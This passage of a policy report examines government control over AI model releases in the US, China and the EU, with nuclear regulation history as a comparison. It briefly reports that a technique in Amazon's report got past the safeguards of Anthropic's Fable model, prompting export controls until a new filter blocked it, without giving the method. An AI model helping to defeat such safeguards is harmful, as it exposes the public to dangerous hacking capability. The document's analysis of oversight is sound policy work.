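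Control over releases would give the government more leverage than a purchasing rule, because a company can give up a federal contract more easily than its whole market. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content before they allow its release. Both warnings are plausible, because a court has found that the same administration retaliated against a developer for its speech. But neither organisation points to a release that officials delayed because of a model's opinions, and the conditions that Lutnick listed for Fable's return all concerned security.

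### Precaution or punishment?

Defenders of the June controls cite the danger first, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could remove Fable's safeguards, the public would have something close to Mythos. David Sacks says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours before they turned to export controls. Congress had not given them a better tool, and waiting for one could have taken years.

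Days before the letter, Anthropic's Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. But the company objected to the process, which it thought should be set out in a statute, open, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

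Critics doubt that Fable was the real reason for the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a licensing system may be necessary, but calls this version arbitrary because officials applied no formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that the existing feud with Anthropic makes the government's motive hard to judge. Hegseth weakened the government's case by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

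The technical evidence also favours the critics, at least as Anthropic presents it. When the company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

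Anthropic had an interest in that result. Its comparison shows only that the tasks in the report were easy, so the same trick might have worked on harder ones. Anthropic says the trick exposed nothing unique to Mythos, but the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge that claim.

### Did the government treat similar models alike?

Comparing how officials treated similar models can help separate the two explanations. If they were worried about hacking, their decisions would depend on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. If they wanted to punish Anthropic, they would probably have treated its competitors' similar models more leniently.

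| Model | What the government did | When it acted | How long the restriction lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | Ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals | Three days after release | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals | Three days after release to partners | 14 days for approved US organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI for a limited preview | Before release | 12 days until its reported clearance |
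| GPT-5.5 | No reported restriction | | |

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the GPT-5.6 case as settling whether the administration had singled out Anthropic. The case is decent evidence that it had not. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, yet it also had to hold back its most advanced model, for almost as long.

The restrictions took very different forms, though. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order that took away a product its customers were already using. The government can explain the difference by saying that Anthropic had refused a request and OpenAI had not. To test that explanation, another company would have to refuse a request about a similar model.

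The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. Rozenshtein wrote in June that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report without any trick, as Anthropic says, the report alone was a poor reason to withdraw Fable. The government would need to argue that Fable could do much more harm than GPT-5.5 once its safeguards failed. Fable might be able to, since it has the same underlying model as Mythos.

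The way the controls ended fits precaution better than an attempt to gain leverage in the Pentagon dispute. The government let Fable return after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. None of the reported conditions required Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which an administration seeking leverage would presumably have wanted. But an official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences. If that was the real condition, the fault in Fable's safeguards mattered less than officials suggested.

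The NSA's test results could settle much of this. If Fable and GPT-5.6 both scored above the threshold and GPT-5.5 scored below it, the pattern of restrictions would look reasonable. The government's written requests to each company would also help, especially their dates. Without these records, precaution seems the more likely explanation for the June controls, though resentment of Anthropic may well have made officials quicker to use them. But a court saw the government's justification for the February ban and found that it didn't support the ban.

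### Did the leading companies gain?

The system's first two targets were Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that critics most often accuse of wanting regulation to protect them. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best public model. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

Some of the damage will outlast the controls. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Foreign customers now have a reason to keep a supplier that the US government can't cut off. Makers of open models also gained an advantage because the August framework doesn't cover them. The leading closed-model developers don't appear to have designed this system for their own benefit.

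Just Security argues that large AI companies could still benefit from the programme. The June order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Large companies with good access to the White House may prefer this to a law passed by Congress, because they can influence private decisions more easily than public ones. They got at least one concession, as an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days with a new model, and press reports suggest that the cut to 30 was important in winning over the industry. This is some evidence that companies influenced the programme, but to weaken it rather than to keep out rivals.

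Anthropic also came out of the dispute with a larger role in setting the rules. It promised the government dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power, far more than a smaller developer could offer. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of failures in a model's safeguards. The work is useful because the lack of such a scale was part of the problem in June. But if officials adopt it, the largest companies will have written the standard for when the government may act against them.

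Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It also develops its own AI models, so its part in the affair could look like a company using the state against a competitor, but nothing in the public accounts shows that it wanted more than a repair.

The events of 2026 are therefore a strong case of state direction and a weak case of capture. But they did create a privilege worth capturing, because an organisation with trusted-partner status can use a powerful model before its competitors do. The June order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and within a day of it the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies "proactively". Like the airline certificates that Stigler studied, the status is scarce and valuable, and officials help decide who receives it. The Civil Aeronautics Board,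 however, awarded its certificates in public.

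## How do China and the European Union divide control of safety rules between state and industry?

The US government improvised its control over AI releases in a few months, but China and the European Union wrote their rules down first. China's government decides what a model must not output and can keep a service off the market, but companies helped write the tests. EU legislators set duties in a statute and left much of the detail to a code and technical standards, and companies have a large part in drafting both.

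### China's filing system

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government bodies issued together. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or university can develop a model without following them as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask, and officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

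A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that, in practice, generative products need two filings, one for the algorithm with the central internet regulator and one for the service with its provincial office. An app that only calls a model somebody else has filed needs just a local registration. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

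A filing works more like a licence than a notification. The provider submits a safety assessment, and a product already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that the testing requirements at first delayed some launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI. More than 1,200 services are now on the list, so providers can clearly meet the requirements. But the regulator's figures cover only completed filings, so they don't show how many applicants it turned away or how many gave up.

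### One word for two kinds of safety

The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Chinese regulators use it for political content as well as physical harm. The details are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

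| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected works, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, invading privacy | 20 |
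| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | 20 |

A developer needs at least 2,000 questions in all, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Every failure counts equally, whatever the risk. If only 20 of 2,000 questions were about trade secrets, the model could fail all 20 and lose just one percentage point.

Subversion and terrorism are in the same group, and danger to a person's health is in another, which requires fewer than half as many questions per risk. A true answer about an official's misconduct could fail the test if an assessor thought it harmed the national image.

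The most extreme dangers get less attention. An earlier version of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, told providers to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter with this warning, and its list of 31 risks doesn't mention these dangers. An answer that helped someone build a weapon might still count as a threat to national security, but developers don't have to test whether their models would give one.

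China's 2024 rules required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions had to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model couldn't pass by refusing to discuss politics. Developers had to teach their models acceptable answers about politics, which is a much deeper form of control than a list of banned topics.

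The scholars Zou and Zhang read the 2023 measures as particularly concerned with the safety of information content, and the test questions support that reading. The standard also includes ordinary safety measures, such as checks for hidden backdoors and protections for children. But China's published safety rules include demands to change a model's opinions before its release, which critics in the United States could only imagine officials making.

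### Chinese companies helped to write the tests

The 2025 standard lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of which are companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The rest are mostly universities and state institutes, one of which belongs to the Ministry of Public Security. Developers can also run the tests themselves. The 2024 version let a provider assess its own service or hire an outside agency, though senior managers had to sign the report if the assessment was done in-house.

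Officials made some requirements easier for companies as they revised them. The April 2023 draft of the interim measures would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final text they need only take effective measures to improve the data. The 2024 safety requirements called for action against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers set the number.

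Companies presumably wanted these changes, but the published texts don't show who asked for them. Ministries that wanted a strong AI industry had their own reasons to relax the rules. The standard is formally a recommendation. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

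### What government contracts did for Chinese firms

The Chinese state also influences AI companies by buying from them and giving them data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. These contracts can give companies access to surveillance video, which helps them train software they can also sell to private customers.

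Any government contract brings money and prestige, so the three economists had to isolate the effect of the data. They measured how much video each agency could collect, then compared the companies' software output before and after data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a related study they wrote with Andrew Kao, combined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before it. This before-and-after figure is weaker evidence about the effect of the data itself, since a company may win contracts because it is already growing.

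Both studies cover facial recognition before the chatbot boom, when police video was exactly the data that companies needed. Such video is probably much less useful for language models. Still, the studies show how a company can profit from state direction without having lobbied for it, and why it might not resist.

### What China plans next

China had no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, though officials had promised to speed one up. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* quotes a vice minister of justice listing it among the year's priorities. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency announced safety standards covering AI systems from development to operation. The Vietnamese site Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* describes the plan as one of the fullest attempts yet to prevent people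 from losing control of AI. The standards would begin to fill the gap in the current tests.

Wang also promised companies transition periods and trial schemes in particular industries, and said China would keep encouraging open development of AI through 2030. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

Newer Chinese proposals still include political requirements. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports on a draft from the National Data Administration that would forbid AI companies to generate content against national security or "mainstream values". A company could reduce or escape liability by showing that it had obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions, so its legal protection would depend partly on political compliance.

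### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives five examples: people losing control of a model, cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. This list focuses on large-scale harm much more than the Chinese one does, although deciding what counts as "harmful manipulation" could also become a political judgement.

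The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold, so it can respond when developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. The Act has no revenue test that would exempt a small company that trains such a model.

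According to Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, the EU AI Act lets the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts working for the Office evaluate a model, but requires only the provider to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A Brussels Times article, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and that companies building on someone else's model have their own channel for reporting that model's provider.

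*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three advocacy groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Relying on self-declaration leaves companies with a good deal of control, even though the statute is strict.

### Who wrote the code and the standards?

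The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had a Code of Practice drafted to explain how companies could meet them. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which had about 1,000 participants. The final code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

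Two watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that model providers had privileged access. Providers attended special workshops with the experts leading the work, while other participants had fewer chances to speak and sometimes could only vote on questions in an online tool. The Commission had announced these workshops at the start, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to providers. The Act lets the AI Office invite providers to take part and gives civil society a supporting role.

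That is a fair reason to consult providers more often, but not to do so with fewer critics present. The workshops are good evidence that providers had access. To show that providers also had influence, the watchdogs would need to match particular requests with changes between drafts and rule out other reasons for each change. Meta's refusal suggests that at least one large developer didn't get what it wanted.

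For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. In another 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of the associations' joint AI committee worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society.

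Companies made up 56% of the organisations that drafted China's standard. The European figure counts people rather than organisations, so the match is partly a coincidence, but both governments clearly depend on industry for technical expertise. The main difference is that China's list of drafters includes no independent advocacy group, while European consumer groups and trade unions can at least join the discussion.

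In the standards bodies' defence, national delegations have to reach broad agreement, and the Commission can decline to recognise a standard that falls short of the law. Companies also bring knowledge of how their products work. But attending years of technical meetings is expensive, so a formal right to take part helps a small charity much less than it helps Microsoft.

### What the digital omnibus changed

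The European standards were late, and this delayed the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, gives the missing standards as one reason for changing the AI Act's timetable. Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* sets out the new dates, including these:

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
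| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Industry and some member states had pressed for more time. Their request was reasonable, because a company can't easily prove compliance before the standard is finished. But the arrangement creates a bad incentive, because companies that supply experts to a standards committee may profit if it works slowly. Neither the regulation nor Cooley's account contains evidence that they delayed the work on purpose.

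The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The new definition depends on the system's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider". The change should keep convenience features out of the high-risk category, but it also gives companies more say in how the law classifies their products.

Other changes went against industry. The legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to let companies skip registration for systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. They gave the AI Office more power over systems built on a developer's own model. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of mixed bargain.

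### Who can refuse a release, and who can appeal?

| | China | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the tests? | A state committee lists the risks, with companies among the drafters, and developers write the questions | The Act and the code describe the risks, and developers choose most of the tests |
| Who runs them? | The developer or an agency it hires | The developer, and the AI Office or its experts if they choose |
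| Who can stop a model? | The internet regulator, before or after launch | The Commission, mainly after launch |
| Who hears an appeal? | Administrative reviewers or Chinese courts, in principle | The EU's courts |

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval. If a model breaks the rules, the Commission can restrict it, withdraw it from the market, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

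China's interim measures give users a right to complain but set out no appeal for a developer whose filing fails. General administrative law offers one, but a developer that depends on the same regulator for its next filing has a strong reason not to sue.

The Commission has used its new powers cautiously. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The advocacy groups behind the open letter want the Commission to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

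### European champions and American pressure

European governments have tried to protect their own companies too. In November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to oppose binding rules for the models underlying AI products, and wanted codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had an AI developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O's lobbying for Mistral, which two of Wei and colleagues' experts described, had a similar aim. The three governments lost the main argument, because the final Act has binding duties, but they showed that a state can weaken a safety rule to serve its own industrial interests.

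The EU's rules on the most advanced models apply mainly to American companies, so strict enforcement could also help European ones. The open letter argues that full enforcement would benefit them. The US government can therefore call the rules protectionist, whatever their merits. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. If the Commission then treated an American developer leniently, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had accepted the company's arguments or given in to US pressure.

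## What does the history of nuclear regulation show?

Most AI safety rules are too new to judge by their results. American nuclear power has a much longer record, which begins with almost complete state control in 1946 and includes two decades in which one agency both promoted the industry and regulated it. Historians have read many of the agency's internal papers, so they can compare what officials said in public with what they knew.

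### One commission with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. It stressed secrecy and weapons and did not let companies sell nuclear power. A new five-member body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the whole programme.

Congress let companies in with a second Act in 1954, although the country had no urgent need for more electricity. According to Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, the main motives were prestige and the fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". The 1954 Act told the AEC to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers, while continuing to make weapons. Walker considers these jobs incompatible in many respects. (Walker was the official historian of the agency that replaced the AEC,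 which could criticise its predecessor at little cost to itself.)

Companies were interested but cautious, because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants for years. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) therefore had to attract the firms it was about to regulate. It offered to do research for them in its national laboratories, subsidised some of their own research, and waived fuel charges for seven years. It also tried to write safety rules that wouldn't put them off.

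In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, but is much more complex than an ordinary reactor. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC refused to show this report to Michigan's governor and approved construction by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

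The nuclear industry's biggest favour from the government was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provided $500 million of government cover on top of private insurance and capped the industry's liability for an accident. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided further cover. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's sponsors, picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident would cause.

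A company made a specific demand and Congress largely met it, which is good evidence of influence. The case for capture is weaker, because Congress and the AEC wanted nuclear power for their own reasons and the Act gave accident victims a source of compensation. Anderson also used the bill to impose reforms on the AEC, requiring it to publish the advisory committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to save the bill.

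### What the safety researchers wanted to test

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fuel is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system floods the core with more water. For small reactors, experts expected the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted.

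In the late 1960s, manufacturers went from building plants of 200 megawatts or less to designing plants of 1,000 megawatts, but they didn't enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. A molten core might now burn through the floor. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, but engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

In 1966, the advisory committee drafted a letter urging the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to look for ways a plant could withstand a melted core. The commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's longer official history, *Containing the Atom*. They thought such an accident was very unlikely, and they feared that the letter would alarm the public and hurt the industry. The committee agreed after the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed a task force on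 the problem, though some members protested. A year later, the task force reported that a meltdown was improbable but that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did.

Researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho planned to build a 50-megawatt reactor full of instruments, deprive it of cooling water, and record what happened. Work on this Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) began in 1963, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*.

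In 1964 Milton Shaw became director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts that he came from the Navy's nuclear programme and had led the team behind the country's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Shaw thought emergency cooling should be reliable enough to keep fuel from ever melting, and that research should concentrate on prevention. He also saw little point in an experiment with the wrong parts and materials, because nobody could repeat it. He imposed strict quality standards on the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) and changed its purpose to checking the computer models that regulators would use to judge emergency cooling systems.

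These were respectable reasons, but the project stalled. The standards were so demanding that suppliers refused to bid to supply one of the pumps. Construction stopped in May 1968 for more than a year, and the expected completion date slipped to 1971 and then to beyond 1973. Meanwhile, the AEC took money from LOFT and other safety research on ordinary reactors and spent it on developing breeders, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff and the advisory committee. Seaborg called the breeder "a priority national goal".

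### A surprise from a nine-inch core

While LOFT was delayed, the Idaho researchers ran smaller experiments, called the semiscale tests, between November 1970 and March 1971. They used electricity to heat a model core nine inches long (a real one was 144 inches), let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

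The model differed from a real reactor in design as well as size, so the tests didn't prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power station. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how emergency cooling would perform.

For the first time, Seaborg asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The timing was awkward because utilities wanted faster licences and Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria, which took effect without the usual time for comment. They effectively limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

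News of the tests got out anyway, and critics called for a halt to new licences. The AEC held public hearings that began in early 1972 and lasted 135 days. Ford and Kendall (1974), who represented the critics, point out that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), Daniel Ford testified that a surprising number of people at the AEC's own laboratories disagreed with its official position. Ford was a campaigner, but Walker also found that laboratory scientists shared some of the critics' doubts.

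The final rule made some small but important changes to the interim criteria. The critics did less well in court, where a federal appeals court in 1975 upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

Officials clearly steered safety research in this dispute. According to Idaho National Laboratory's history, its scientists learned from the struggle over LOFT that they were losing their early freedom to define their own research problems. But these accounts don't show that companies asked the AEC to underfund LOFT. The AEC and its overseers in Congress wanted breeders because they hoped for almost unlimited energy, and poor management and the change of design also delayed the project. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this looks more like state direction that happened to suit the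 industry than like capture.

The AEC also defied the industry at times. In June 1971, the same month as the interim criteria, it proposed cutting the radioactivity that plants could release by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. The steering of research had a limited effect, because the Idaho tests still led to stricter rules within months. Those rules might have come years earlier if the AEC had made LOFT a priority.

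### The split of 1974 and the orders of 2025

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, seemed to accept part of this criticism. He told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles, and called the agency "a referee serving the public interest".

Critics had wanted the AEC broken up to get a tougher regulator, but the final push came from the energy crisis of 1973–74, when President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license nuclear plants faster. Partly in response, Congress separated regulation from promotion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

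After the split, the NRC no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it still faced pressure from politicians who wanted more of it. In the early 2000s, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of applications that never came. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to reform the agency in 2024, and President Trump issued an executive order on reforming it in May 2025. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from the think tank EIRP, finds that the reforms are making the NRC more efficient but warns that further changes could undermine its independence and the public's confidence in it.

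Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, think the 2025 order has already made the NRC less independent. The order directed the NRC to reconsider two long-standing principles of radiation protection. One assumes that any dose, however small, adds some risk of harm, and the other requires plants to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Guerra and Khlaaf don't think either principle has a well-tested replacement.

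Critics also blame AI companies for the looser rules. These companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028 and have pressed for faster nuclear construction. Supporters of looser rules say that the United States must win an AI race, much as officials in 1953 invoked a nuclear power race. Some AI companies are also investing in the nuclear firms they plan to buy power from. If AI companies did bring about the changes, both the nuclear industry and its customers influenced the safety rules. But the administration favours nuclear power and dislikes independent agencies, so it might have issued the order anyway.

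The NRC remained a legally separate agency throughout. Even after a law relieves a regulator of the job of promoting its industry, a president can bring back much of the same pressure without reuniting the two jobs in one agency.

### How the Navy's reactor became the standard

Early state support can also determine which technology an industry uses, and so which technology its safety rules cover. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this happened with nuclear power. Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them, because builders learn from each project and suppliers gather around the leading design. When several such technologies compete, an early lead can decide which one wins, even if it isn't the best.

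Light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, were far ahead of other designs when a civilian market appeared because the US Navy had developed them heavily for submarines. They were entrenched by the time other designs were ready, although in Cowan's account some of those designs were better. A study published by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, also describes the American commercial reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. Shaw's team adapted a naval design for the reactor at Shippingport.

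Manufacturers then sold plants at a loss to extend the lead. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to stimulate demand. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But orders for nuclear plants rose from four in 1965 to 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49% of the generating capacity utilities bought.

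Cowan's account of the light-water reactor's head start is convincing. It is harder to show that another design would have done better, because no other design was scaled up in the same way or faced the same public opposition and regulation. It is also easy to give the state too much credit. The AEC put money and years of political effort into breeder reactors, but American utilities never adopted them widely. Government support seems to have worked best when it produced a design that companies could sell early.

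Once one reactor design dominates, regulators gain most of their experience with it, which can make other designs harder to approve. In 2019 Congress directed the NRC to start work on a technology-neutral way to license advanced reactors. Developers of new designs had needed one, which suggests that the existing process suited light-water plants better. A safety rule can therefore protect an established technology even if nobody lobbied for it to.

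### Was the later regulator too cautious?

Many people make the opposite complaint about the NRC, that its costly rules held back nuclear power. Costs did rise. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) compared 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, which means that costs multiplied by about 2.15 each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

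These figures complicate Cowan's argument, which relies on builders getting better with practice. If they did get better, other changes raised costs by more than this saved. Light water may have stayed ahead because utilities expected costs to fall, or because a rival design would have faced the same problems without any head start.

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, interprets this as a sign that plants needed many more engineers and managers. It notes that the growth in materials was far too small to explain the rise.

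Safety rules could create a lot of that work, but so could bad planning. In 1988, a government cost database listed several causes, including a growing number of safety rules, designs that kept changing in response to them, inspections, and low morale. It didn't show how much each one contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues could estimate how much each cause contributed only for the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They calculated how much changes in thickness, prices and speed of work had each added to the cost, then used patents, articles and engineering knowledge to assign these changes to broader causes. Safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction accounted for about 30% of the increase, and research and redesign for about another 30%. Most of the rest, about 40%, came from other declines in performance on site. In one survey, for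 example, construction workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

The 30% figure applies only to the containment building. Direct spending on that building was just 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, and safety rules may matter more there than in other parts of the plant. But 30% probably understates the role of safety in the building. Part of the redesign was for safety, since it let the building cool naturally in an emergency, and constant changes to the rules may have worsened morale and planning. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change.

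The study did not measure the benefits of regulation, so even an exact share would not show that the NRC was too cautious. A rule that adds to the cost of a plant may be worth it if it prevents an expensive accident. The evidence does make it hard to blame regulation alone for the industry's troubles. Construction productivity fell most sharply just after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which led to new rules. Early AEC officials had worried that an accident, as well as too much regulation, could kill the industry.

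### Does the comparison work for AI?

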